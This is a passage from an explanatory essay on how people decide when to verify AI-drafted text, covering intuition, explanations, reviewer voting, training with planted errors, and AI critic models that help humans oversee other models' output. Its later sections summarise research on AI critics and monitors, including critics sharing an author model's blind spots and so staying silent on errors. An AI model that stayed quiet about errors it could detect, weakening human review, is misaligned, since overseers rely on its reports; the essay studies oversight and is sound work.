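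Participants drew on three kinds of intuition to overrule the AI. Some had a strong sense of the right answer. One believed that truck drivers who haul private goods earn a lot, and ignored a prediction that contradicted this. Some had intuitions about particular details, such as how much age should matter, and used them to find fault with the AI's explanation. Others had intuitions about the AI's limitations, for example after seeing it get similar cases wrong.

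People with a strong intuition tended to discount the AI's output if it disagreed with them. If it agreed, they decided quickly, sometimes without looking at the explanation. People with a weak intuition studied the explanation more closely, and usually accepted the prediction if they found nothing wrong or couldn't understand the explanation. So people who felt slightly uneasy often accepted the output without checking anything beyond what the AI had told them.

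The type of explanation made a difference. Feature-based explanations showed how much each detail counted towards the prediction. Example-based explanations showed two similar past cases, with the AI's prediction and the right answer for each.

| Share of decisions that were correct | Alone | With feature-based explanations | With example-based explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
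| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

The AI alone scored 62.5 per cent. With example-based explanations, people beat both that score and their own unaided score in the profession and income tasks. With feature-based explanations, they beat both scores only in the profession task, and their improvement over working alone could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, feature-based explanations made people less accurate than they were without help, though the drop in the income task could be due to chance. Example-based explanations caused no clear drop. They gave people a usable warning sign, because whenever the AI got both examples wrong, its prediction was wrong too.

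In the profession task, participants with feature-based explanations gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one ten times. In four of those cases, they accepted the prediction even though they had disagreed with the explanation. Participants were also often wrong about which explanations helped them. Of the eleven who preferred feature-based explanations, seven did better with examples.

These figures are only suggestive because the study had just 26 participants. The participants weren't experts in either task, and the AI systems were simple classifiers. A language model usually gives a written argument, which is closer to the less helpful kind of explanation, and rarely shows its record on similar cases.

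Later studies also suggest that explanations are a weak defence against wrong answers. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations made people slightly better overall at following right advice and overriding wrong advice, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7 per cent of the time) as without them (40.0 per cent). *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments on how people handle false AI answers. People relied less on wrong answers when those answers cited sources or contained noticeable inconsistencies, whereas explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. If the pharmacist feels slightly uneasy about an answer, asking the AI system to explain it is probably a bad way to check it.

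### Why people check, and why they don't

Members of the public already use suspicion to decide when to check. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States between 8 and 14 May 2025. They asked an open question about whether, why and how people checked AI results, and 890 people gave a usable answer. Of these, 75 per cent said they checked at least sometimes, including 13 per cent who always did, and 24 per cent said they rarely or never checked. A quarter described comparing the output with other sources, often through a search engine.

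Eleven per cent said they checked when a result looked suspicious or absurd, or contradicted something they knew. Others checked because the topic was important, because they would have to answer for the result at work, or because they had caught mistakes before. People who didn't check said that their tasks were unimportant, that they trusted the AI, or that checking defeated the purpose of using it to save time.

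Many of these reasons correspond to parts of the threshold. A missed error does more harm in important work, and people in a hurry are objecting to the time a check takes. Kelley and colleagues worry that people who wait for suspicion will skip the check when the errors are hard to spot. I think they are right, but waiting for suspicion can still be sensible if the chance of an error when nothing feels wrong is below the threshold. Hardly anyone outside a formal test knows that chance. Some respondents had stopped checking because they had come to trust the AI. That is reasonable if their checks kept finding nothing wrong, but not if they had merely heard of no problems.

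People may also overstate how much they check. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to classify 368,644 replies people sent after a chatbot made a claim they could check. Only 28.7 per cent of the replies asked for support or disputed the claim. This doesn't contradict the survey, since the study counted replies instead of people, and someone may have looked up the answer in another window without mentioning it.

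Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, built on Chen's work with a survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Among those who used language models, 38 per cent said they always verified the output, 51 per cent did so selectively and 11 per cent never did. One respondent wrote that if answers seemed strange, "I follow my gut instinct". Ryser and colleagues recommend using intuition to detect errors, especially when verification isn't feasible. That advice is reasonable when an answer feels wrong, because unease can stop someone from using a bad answer, but it is risky to trust an answer because it feels right when there is no way to check whether that feeling is justified.

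### From a feeling to a finding

Once the pharmacist has decided to check a draft, she needs to turn a vague feeling into a claim that she can look up. She can do this in five steps:

1. **Record the feeling.** She scores her unease from 0 to 4 before she discusses the draft with anyone.
2. **Locate the passage.** She rereads the draft a paragraph at a time and marks where the feeling is strongest. If no passage stands out, she lists what a complete answer should contain and looks for what is missing.
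3. **Name the claim.** She writes down what would have to be false for her unease to be justified.
4. **Check the claim against a source.** The source must be independent of the draft, such as the patient's record or the current guideline.
5. **Record the result.** She notes whether she found an error, found none or couldn't check, and which source she used.

In the draft about switching blood thinners, she might score her unease at 3 and find it strongest in the paragraph on timing. If her unease is justified, the draft must give the wrong gap between the last dose of the old medicine and the first dose of the new one. She can check this by looking up the gap in the guideline, then the patient's kidney function in the record, because the right gap may depend on it.

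She records her score first because other people's opinions can change it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a paper on forecasting, cites research in which people who saw one another's predictions formed more similar opinions, which can make the group less accurate. Discussion can still help once everyone has recorded a score. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites an experiment in which one minute of small-group discussion improved on people's independent judgements.

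The fourth step is easy to do badly. A phrase such as "according to current guidelines" is part of the draft being checked, so a reviewer still has to find the guideline. Biswas and Lin's software detected appeals to research, experts or some other authority in 31.9 per cent of chatbot answers, although they estimate that a third of those detections were mistaken. Only 1.3 per cent of the answers contained a web address. Asking the chatbot "are you sure?" doesn't help much either, because the reply comes from the system that made the claim.

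The pharmacist should also be careful with drafts whose conclusion she agrees with. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people who agreed more with a model's answer were less likely to detect errors in its reasoning. This is a correlation, and people may have agreed because they missed the error. Still, if she would have recommended the same medicine herself, she has reason to read the dosing instructions more slowly.

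### When to stop looking

If the pharmacist checks a draft and finds nothing, the draft may still be wrong. Suppose again that her check finds 80 per cent of errors. Of the 345 drafts that worry her, 60 are flawed, and she finds the error in 48. That leaves 12 flawed drafts among the 297 in which she found nothing, so the chance that any one of these is flawed is about 4 per cent. This is well below the 12.5 per cent threshold, so she should stop checking and send the draft, even if it still bothers her.

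With a worse AI system, she should keep checking after a first check finds nothing. If 20 per cent of all drafts are flawed, half the drafts that worry her are flawed, and a check that finds nothing reduces the chance of an error only to about 17 per cent. A second check is worth another 10 minutes. If that also finds nothing, the chance drops to just under 4 per cent and she can stop.

This calculation assumes that the second check could find what the first one missed. Rereading the same guideline probably wouldn't, so she should use a different source or ask a colleague. Spending more time on the same check is also likely to help less and less. In the example in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a mathematical model of when to hand work to an AI system, the reviewer finds fewer errors with each extra unit of effort. If she can't find any source for a claim, she hasn't checked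 it, and she should remove it from the reply or pass the question to someone who can answer it.

A reviewer who finds no error in a draft that feels wrong should record "none found" rather than "false alarm". A later audit may find an error her check missed, which would mean her unease was justified.

### Whether putting a feeling into words distorts it

Naming a suspect claim means describing a feeling, and some evidence suggests that describing a perception can damage it, an effect psychologists call *verbal overshadowing*. In Schooler and Engstler-Schooler's original experiments, people who had described a face in detail were worse at recognising it afterwards. Twenty-three laboratories later repeated one of the experiments, and their combined results showed the same effect, according to *No relationship between researcher impact and replication effect*. *Lineup identification in young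 and older witnesses* found that witnesses in both age groups picked the culprit out of a line-up less often if they had first described him.

Most of the earlier experiments used only line-ups that included the culprit, so their results can't show whether describing a face makes people worse at telling faces apart or merely more reluctant to choose anyone.

Verbal overshadowing may be weaker in someone who reviews text. *Verbal Overshadowing of Memories for Fencing Movements Is Mediated by Expertise* explains that the effect is likely when people perceive something better than they can describe it, and doesn't occur when they can do both about equally well. Few people have good words for the shape of a nose, but a pharmacist has precise words for doses, intervals and interactions. She can also look back at the draft, whereas a witness has only a memory. None of these experiments tested people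 who were looking for errors in documents, so these differences are only reasons for optimism.

The reviewer scores her unease before she tries to explain it, so a poor explanation can't change the score. In the third step she names a claim in the draft, which is easier than explaining her unease. If she can't name one, she should keep the score and check the claims that would do the most harm if they were wrong. The neonatal nurses needed an interviewer's help to name their cues, so a reviewer who can't name hers in two minutes may still be responding to real ones.

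### Asking several reviewers

A department can also act on the unease of more than one person. Suppose three reviewers read all 2,000 drafts separately, each with the pharmacist's hit rate of 60 per cent and false-alarm rate of 15 per cent. If their mistakes are independent, at least two of them will be uneasy about a flawed draft with a probability of:

3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648

The same sum for sound drafts, with 0.15 in place of 0.6, gives 0.061. Requiring two uneasy reviewers therefore catches about 65 per cent of wrong drafts and flags about 6 per cent of sound ones. The chance that a flagged draft is wrong rises from 17.4 to about 36 per cent.

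| Reviewers who feel uneasy | Flawed drafts | Sound drafts | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1,167 | 0.5% |
| One | 29 | 618 | 4.5% |
| Two | 43 | 109 | 28% |
| Three | 22 | 6 | 77% |

When only one of the three reviewers is uneasy, the chance of an error is slightly lower than the 5 per cent for an average draft, because the other two reviewers' lack of unease outweighs it. At a threshold of 10 per cent, the department should check a draft only when two or three reviewers are uneasy. It would then check about 180 drafts instead of 345 and catch five more errors. But each extra reviewer has to read 2,000 drafts, which at the prices used above pays only if each reading takes about half a minute or less.

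Real reviewers gain less because they tend to miss the same things. In *Enhancing mitosis quantification and detection in meningiomas with computational digital pathology* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 41 pathologists and trainees marked dividing cells in 48 images of brain tumours. On average, individuals found 66.7 per cent of the dividing cells, and 75 per cent of the cells they marked were really dividing. Majority votes in random groups of three raised the share of correct marks to 89.7 per cent, but the groups found only 69.9 per cent of the dividing cells. Groups of 37 found 72.4 per cent. If the misses had been independent, a majority of 37 would have found about 98 per cent. Some dividing cells were evidently hard for almost everyone to spot.

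Experts can also miss errors in AI output. *EduPanel* (2026) had 12 experts rate teaching videos. One video placed DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 accepted the explanation as essentially correct, but an AI judge caught the mistake.

Suppose the three reviewers in the pharmacist's department share a blind spot, so that 40 of the 100 flawed drafts contain nothing any of them could notice. Each reviewer is then uneasy about those 40 no more often than about sound drafts. To reach a hit rate of 60 per cent, each must be uneasy about 90 per cent of the other 60. Requiring two uneasy reviewers then catches 61 flawed drafts instead of 65, hardly more than the 60 that one reviewer catches alone.

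Shared false alarms are a bigger problem. If a tenth of the error-free drafts are also clumsy in a way that bothers each reviewer nine times out of ten, the chance that a draft contains an error when two reviewers both feel uneasy about it falls from 36 to about 23 per cent.

An AI system's mistakes can also be the ones people would make themselves. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a procedure in which a person and an AI system judge each case separately, and a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, decides when they disagree. In all 10 datasets tested, the procedure was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. But when the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47 per cent of the time. The procedure was still more accurate because the AI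 was right in 77 per cent of cases.

A majority vote also performs badly on errors that most reviewers miss, even if they judge independently. If each of the three reviewers senses a plausible false detail 25 per cent of the time, at least two will sense it only 16 per cent of the time. Reviewers may also differ in skill. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* found that groups reading spine images beat their best member only when the members were about equally accurate. If testing shows that one pharmacist is much better than her two colleagues at sensing wrong dosing intervals, her unease about an interval should be enough to trigger a check, even if they feel none.

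## Training reviewers with examples and answers

Extra reviewers add little if they all miss the same errors, so a department may do better to train the ones it has. If Kahneman and Klein are right about how people acquire intuition, reviewers need practice on cases that contain valid cues, with a clear answer soon after each one. The pharmacist rarely gets this kind of practice from her ordinary queue, but a colleague can put together a set of drafts that provides it.

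### Learning from answers alone

The clearest experiment on this kind of practice used a related task, telling AI text from human text. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first 500 words of a Czech text and asked it to continue in the same style. They made 672 pairs in many genres, each matching about 100 words of GPT-4o's continuation with about 100 words of the human author's continuation.

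The participants were 254 native Czech speakers, mostly graduates, with an average age of 24. Each judged 17 randomly chosen pairs of texts, plus three attention checks. For each pair, they chose the text that was easier to read and the one they thought a person had written, then rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Nobody told them what to look for. One group saw the right answer after every pair, and the other saw only a summary at the end.

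People who saw the answers were right 65.1 per cent of the time, compared with 55.4 per cent for the others. Only the group with answers improved over time. Its odds of a correct choice rose by about 5 per cent with each pair, which over 20 pairs would take someone from just over 50 per cent correct to about 75 per cent. The results for individual pairs were too noisy to show whether the improvement was that steady.

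Average confidence was about the same in both groups, at 4.2 with answers and 4.3 without. But people who got no answers did worst when they felt surest, and were right less than half the time when they gave the highest confidence score. In the group with answers, the most confident choices were mostly right, but the statistical model showed no clear link between confidence and accuracy. The evidence that answers stopped confidence from being misleading is therefore stronger than the evidence that they made it a good guide.

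The answers also corrected some false beliefs about AI style. Participants seem to have expected AI text to be formal and tightly connected, use many nouns, and shift between topics. Without answers, they did better on pairs where the AI text fit this description, but with answers, these features made almost no difference.

Participants were slower to give up the idea that the more readable text was human, although they rated the AI text as more readable in about 70 per cent of pairs. Those who weren't given answers had 7.9 times the odds of being right when they found the human text easier to read, and those who were given answers still had 3.4 times the odds. A few people in the group without answers were wrong so consistently that they were probably following a false rule, but nobody in the group with answers did this.

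These findings concern authorship, not error. Milička and colleagues told GPT-4o that its text need not be factually correct, and participants never had to judge whether it was. But about twenty answers changed which cues participants relied on, even though nobody had named the cues. The pharmacist could benefit in the same way from practice on errors that leave cues.

Advance instruction seems to help less. *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025) describes an earlier study in which Clark and colleagues tried three kinds of brief training: guidelines, annotated examples, and comparisons of human and AI text. Accuracy rose from chance to only 55 per cent. Clark's participants judged text from the older GPT-3, so the two studies are only loosely comparable.

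### Training people to find errors

Direct evidence on training people to find errors in AI output is limited. The ideal experiment would randomly assign reviewers to be trained or not, then test both groups on new errors. The closest recent studies each lack part of this design.

One trial shows that general training in AI is not enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had already taken a course on AI. The course was to cover what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output, according to the trial's registry entry, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025). It lasted 20 hours, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The doctors worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT. The researchers had planted serious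 errors in ChatGPT's suggestions for a randomly selected half of the doctors.

The newsletter AI-Rx reports that the errors were in three of the six cases, and that doctors who received the flawed suggestions averaged 73.3 per cent diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others. Since all the doctors had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course helped, but it does show that doctors who had studied how to evaluate AI output could still be misled by it.

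Computing teachers have tried having students practise on planted errors. For *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), researchers inserted small, realistic bugs into AI-written code and gave students feedback as they repaired it, over 2,636 sessions. The study examined how students responded to the bugs, how they repaired them and what they thought of the exercise. It did not test whether these students later found more bugs than students who had practised on ordinary code, so it does not show whether the practice worked.

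Medical schools are at a similar stage. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which second-year medical students attended a lecture on AI's limits and practiced using a chatbot. It notes that evaluations of automation bias at this point in training are still limited.

Reviewers miss many errors in AI output. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) cites a study in which medical trainees were 55 per cent accurate at detecting false AI statements, and 44 per cent accurate in complex cases. In *EduPanel*, experts objected to 44 per cent of the errors that researchers had planted in an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos, and to 10 per cent of its correct ratings. They caught 55 per cent of the largest errors but only 29 per cent of the smallest. They also rarely changed their own ratings, even when they had noticed a problem with the AI's.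 Training therefore has to teach reviewers what to do about an error as well as how to notice it.

### Faces and medical images

Studies of images offer better evidence that short training can work, although looking at a picture is very different from reading a draft. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025), the training took about five minutes. Participants saw six AI-generated faces with the flaws pointed out, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or an odd hairline. They then judged ten faces, learning the answer after each, and looked at the flawed examples again.

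Some participants were "super-recognisers", people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. The table gives d′ for separate groups of trained and untrained people. Cohen's d, calculated here from the published averages, is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Participants and task | d′ without training | d′ with training | Cohen's d |
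|---|---|---|---|
| Super-recognisers, one face at a time | 0.02 | 0.74 | 1.2 |
| Ordinary participants, one face at a time | −0.49 | −0.07 | 0.8 |
| Super-recognisers, choosing from a pair | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary participants, choosing from a pair | −0.32 | −0.09 | 0.4 |

Training helped ordinary participants a lot when they saw one face at a time, but it only brought them up to the level of guessing. Before training they had done worse than guessing because the AI faces looked more real to them than the real ones. Trained participants also took nearly twice as long over each face, so some of the gain may have come from greater care. Gray and colleagues cite one earlier study in which training raised accuracy by about 10 per cent and another in which three training methods made no statistically clear difference.

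A half-hour course had a similar effect on professionals. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), analysts' accuracy at telling real images from AI-generated ones rose from 72 to 82 per cent. They also mistook fewer real images for AI-generated ones, so they had not simply become more suspicious.

Medical researchers have tested longer practice. In *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs*, Chen, HolcDorf and colleagues (2017) showed hip X-rays to about 140 people with no medical training, mostly undergraduates. The participants said whether each hip was fractured. If they were wrong, they saw the image again with arrows marking any fracture. Nobody taught them rules for reading an X-ray.

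The five best students in each experiment improved so quickly that the researchers estimated they would match qualified radiologists after about 1,120 images and 52 minutes. The average student still hadn't reached the level of first- and second-year trainee radiologists after 1,280 images. *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs* (2020) points out that hip fractures may be unusually easy to see, because the novices did better than chance before any training.

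In the experiments, students who practised only on difficult images saw more images but did worse afterwards than students who practised on a random selection (Cohen's d was 0.85). Showing students 320 images twice worked about as well as showing them 640 different ones.

Practice may not help everyone. During the training in *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms* (2023), d′ tended to rise for nine people and fall for six. Some of the six may have been learning too, since scores vary by chance, but a department shouldn't assume that everyone who completes a course has improved.

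It is also unclear how long these gains last. Milička's group measured improvement within a single session, and Chen and HolcDorf's group tested its students straight after training. The University of Reading's *Five minutes of training could help you spot fake AI faces* leaves it to future research to determine whether the face training has a lasting effect.

Practice could also take too long. The hip-fracture students spent about three seconds on each image. If the pharmacist spent two minutes on each draft, 1,120 drafts would take her more than 37 hours. The Czech participants learned something from about twenty short texts, so she may need far fewer drafts, but nobody has measured how many.

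### Why people miss rare errors

Practice sets usually contain a much higher proportion of errors than the job does, and people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes experiments by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of images did.

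*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before they would report one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) did not clearly change. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be lower. Professionals such as radiologists and baggage screeners showed no clear advantage over novices.

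If reviewing drafts works the same way, a low share of flawed drafts could raise the pharmacist's threshold for feeling uneasy. Her d′ would stay at 1.3, but at the higher threshold from an earlier example, her hit rate would fall from 60 to 36 per cent. Of the 100 flawed drafts among her 2,000, she would miss 64 instead of 40.

Immediate answers can make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies where people learned after every image whether they were right. When targets are rare, people nearly always learn that nothing was there, which probably teaches them to expect nothing. Summaries after a block of images had no clear effect, but all the evidence on them came from one publication. In some sorting tasks without answers, people have shifted the opposite way and counted more borderline cases as targets. The effect on the pharmacist may therefore depend on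 the feedback she gets, which is mostly about false alarms.

*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation, which suggests that breaks and shorter sessions would help more than changing what reviewers expect.

### Fake threats in airport baggage

Airports in many countries use a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener spots it, the system immediately reveals that the threat was fake. Airports use it mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance. In the United States, a screener whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

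Inserted targets may also counter the low-prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including responding more slowly and searching in pairs. The only one that helped was a burst of images in which targets were common and people were told the answers, but it also increased false alarms.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) scattered the extra targets through the task instead, much as airports do. Students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10 per cent of which contained a T. Adding 50 displays that each contained a T and were followed by the answer helped the students find more of the original targets, with hardly any extra false alarms.

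The benefit was limited to the type of target inserted. In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When all the inserted targets were Ts, the students found more Ts but no more Os. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that students looked first at shapes that resembled the target inserted most often, which may explain the result. A department that seeds only wrong doses could likewise make its reviewers better at noticing wrong doses but no better at noticing missing blood tests.

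Becker and colleagues concluded that the inserted targets worked mainly by making targets seem more common, not by teaching people through the answers. If so, the benefit may fade when the insertions stop, and producing it may take many insertions. The 50 extra displays raised the share containing a target from 10 to 25 per cent. To reach 25 per cent in the pharmacist's queue, a colleague would have to add about 530 flawed drafts to the usual 2,000. The 40 seeded drafts in the pharmacist's earlier test were enough to measure her hit rate roughly, but they may be too few to change how common she expects flaws to be.

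*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that readers in simulated breast screening caught no more cancers when known cases were inserted than when two people read each image. That comparison doesn't show whether inserting known cases would help someone who works alone, as the pharmacist does.

### Whether this applies to reading

People who review AI text are also looking for something rare, but they may miss it for a different reason. A screener can miss a gun because she never looks at that corner of the bag, whereas a pharmacist who reads a draft from start to finish has probably seen the wrong dose and failed to recognise it as wrong. Becker's group found that inserting targets reduced the misses in which students never looked at the target, but had no clear effect on those in which they looked straight at it. If most missed errors in text are of the second kind, seeding a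 queue may help less than it does in visual search.

Rarity can't fully explain missed errors in AI drafts either. In Biro's simulated inbox, 4 of the 18 drafts were flawed, a far higher share than in most real screening, and physicians still missed two thirds of them. Showing physicians more flawed drafts won't by itself teach them to recognise the errors.

Training reviewers on a higher share of errors than they will see on the job can also lead to more false alarms. In *Chest X-ray evaluation training*, van Geel, Kok and colleagues (2019) taught 103 medical students with sets of X-rays that were either 30 or 70 per cent normal. Students who practised on mostly abnormal X-rays later caught more abnormal ones than students who practised on mostly normal ones, but they also made more false alarms.

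Suppose practice with many errors lowers the pharmacist's threshold, so she is uneasy about 78 per cent of flawed drafts and 30 per cent of sound ones. Back in her usual queue, she would catch 18 more errors but also check 285 more sound drafts. At 10 minutes a check, the 303 extra checks take 3,030 minutes, or 168 minutes for each extra error caught. If a missed error wastes 100 minutes, as in the earlier example, the training has made her work less efficient. If it wastes more than 168 minutes, the lower threshold is worthwhile, though her colleague could have achieved the same by asking her to flag weaker doubts.

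### A training programme

Nobody has tested a complete programme for reviewers of AI output, so the one below combines methods that worked in other settings. It has six steps:

1. A colleague collects about 120 practice drafts, half of them flawed and half sound. He leaves out one type of error completely.
2. He explains the other types to the pharmacist briefly, with an example of each.
3. She reads each draft, scores her unease from 0 to 4, names the error if she can, and decides whether to send, check or rewrite the draft.
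4. She then sees the answer, with the faulty passage marked and the source that shows it is wrong.
5. After four sessions of about 30 drafts, she does a fifth at the job's real error share and gets her results only at the end.
6. She takes a final test on new drafts, which include the type of error she has not practised on, and repeats it with fresh drafts three months later.

As in the earlier test, the flawed drafts should reflect the errors the system actually makes. The colleague should mix easy and difficult cases, since the hip-fracture students did worse after practising only on difficult ones. If he has too few drafts, he can reuse them. He should also present the types in random order. *Pilot Evaluation of an Online Resource for Learning Paediatric Chest Radiograph Interpretation* cites evidence that mixed practice works better than practice grouped by type, and that training sets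 work best when 50 to 70 per cent of the cases are abnormal.

Errors in training examples must not come with an accidental cue that gives them away. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), students built their own chatbots using software that was designed to produce fluent, wrong replies whenever a student's instructions were unclear or inconsistent. These deliberate errors stopped once the instructions improved. A reviewer trained this way might conclude that an AI system with good instructions can be trusted.

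Sound drafts matter because a reviewer has to learn what normal looks like. According to *Interpretation difficulty of normal versus abnormal radiographs using a pediatric example*, expert radiologists seem to notice where an image differs from their mental picture of a normal one, instead of scanning the image systematically. But a breast radiologist interviewed for *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists* said that courses don't usually teach people to read normal cases. When a passage in a sound draft worries the pharmacist, her colleague should show her why it is correct.

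The pharmacist scores each draft before seeing the answer so that she can't persuade herself afterwards that she knew. She can also use the scores to check how often her strongest feelings were right. The Czech participants improved without being given reasons, but they only had to learn which text in each pair was human. If the pharmacist hears only that a long draft is "flawed", she may attribute her unease to the wrong sentence.

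The brief explanation comes first because van Geel's group also found that students who practised before any instruction caught about as many abnormal X-rays as the others but made more false alarms. The explanation should stay short because a long list of features can disrupt experienced people's routines.

The session length of 30 drafts is a guess based on *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), in which people judged whether news was real and whether AI had written it. After about 30 items, they became less accurate and called more items fake. The drafts may be longer than those items, so the colleague should shorten the sessions if she does worse towards the end. The fifth session gives her threshold a chance to readjust before she returns to her queue. Delaying the results keeps her from seeing a long run of answers in which nothing was wrong.

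The colleague should choose an unpractised type of error that leaves a sign, such as a conflict with the patient's record. Plausible false details would be a poor choice because reviewers may miss them however well they are trained. If the pharmacist improves only on the types she practised, she has learned to recognise those errors, and the department should not expect her to sense others. If she gets worse at the unpractised type, the training may have narrowed her attention.

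One reviewer's results will rarely show whether the programme works. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 60 to 75 per cent, a department would need about 150 flawed drafts in the test before training and another 150 in the test after it. Four reviewers could share them, each judging about 38 in each test. A better design would use more reviewers and train a randomly chosen half of them first. The other half's results would then show how much people improve merely by taking the test twice. The department should also compare false-alarm rates, to check that reviewers haven't only become more suspicious.

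## Tools that point reviewers to possible errors

Like a training course, a tool can make a reviewer more suspicious without making her better at telling flawed drafts from sound ones. If the pharmacist's hit and false-alarm rates both rise when she uses a tool, it may only have lowered her threshold for flagging a draft. If both fall, it may only have reassured her. The tool improves her judgement only if it increases her d′, which measures how well she tells flawed drafts from sound ones.

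### AI critics

An AI critic is a language model that reads an output and writes objections to it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI ran an early test of one, described in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). Reviewers looked for flaws in summaries of stories and articles, some working alone and others with up to eight objections from a critic. Some summaries contained flaws that their human writers had planted and tried to hide. Reviewers found the planted flaw 45 per cent of the time with the critic and 27 per cent without it. The writers judged 71 per cent of the assisted reviewers' objections valid, compared with 73 per cent for unassisted reviewers, so the assisted reviewers weren't simply accepting any objection the critic raised.

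That result covers only flawed summaries. With the critic's help, reviewers objected to 78 per cent of the model's ordinary summaries, compared with 54 per cent without it. These summaries had no planted flaws to check the objections against, so some of the extra objections could be unjustified.

Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) described CriticGPT, a model OpenAI had trained to criticise code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and the researchers compared how many of these bugs CriticGPT and other contractors caught. The contractors who looked for bugs had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each example. CriticGPT caught substantially more bugs than they did but also raised more false or trivial objections.

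Contractors who started from CriticGPT's list and edited it were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone and made fewer false objections, though still more than contractors without help. They often deleted the critic's comments and less often added their own, so they seem to have helped mainly by removing bad objections. A critic can also avoid false objections by writing a shorter list, but it then misses more bugs. The teams balanced thoroughness against false objections better than CriticGPT alone could at any list length. This is good evidence that they were telling real bugs from false ones and not just becoming more cautious.

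McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of CriticGPT on answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which weren't about code. When it flagged a problem, a second contractor read the answer and the criticism. In 24 per cent of these cases, the second contractor decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without a critic, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6 per cent of "flawless" answers. The comparison probably overstates the critic's benefit, because the first group contained only answers it had flagged and its criticisms may have persuaded some contractors.

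Newer critics can check whole scientific papers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve AI reviewers on 30 astrophysics and machine learning papers to which language models had added 357 errors. The best systems caught 71 per cent of the errors in astrophysics and 81 per cent in machine learning. When given only a one-sentence request for a referee's report, three leading models caught 60, 37 and 12 per cent of the astrophysics errors. Detailed instructions raised the lowest figure from 12 to 37 per cent.

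For most systems, fewer than 10 per cent of the objections to papers without inserted errors were clearly false. Mathematical objections were much less reliable, with 30 per cent false in astrophysics and 67 per cent in machine learning. Even a system that makes few false objections may object to every paper. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, raised 106 objections to the 15 astrophysics papers without inserted errors, or about seven per paper. Some may have concerned genuine flaws in the original papers, but a reviewer would still have to assess each objection, because the presence of objections alone wouldn't show which papers had inserted errors.

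No human reviewers took part in the experiment, so it can't show how well they would do that. Detection rates may also be lower in ordinary use, because all the AI review systems tested in *Beyond Imitation* did worse on real mistakes than on planted contradictions.

### When the critic shares the author's blind spots

A critic may miss an error for the same reason that the author model made it. If both models have learned the same wrong interval between two blood thinners, the critic is unlikely to flag it. The pharmacist would then get no warning about an error she may also miss, since she felt uneasy about only two of the eight plausible false details in her test.

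Saunders and colleagues used the same model as author and critic, noting that recognising an error can be easier than avoiding it. With the model's help, reviewers raised more objections to its own summaries. But the 45 per cent figure comes from flaws that people had planted, so it doesn't show how well a model finds errors caused by false information it has learned. The researchers also found that models were better at detecting poor answers than at writing valid objections to them. Reviewers can therefore be misled when a critic raises no objection, even if the model has the relevant information.

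Giving the critic outside evidence is a more direct remedy. Zubeldia and colleagues compared three systems using the same detailed instructions. The first was a single call to the model Claude Opus 4.7, and the second was Claude Code, which used the same model but could also run programs and download papers. The third, Skepthical, has to retrieve the cited papers and check claims against them. The table shows the share of inserted errors each system caught in the astrophysics papers.

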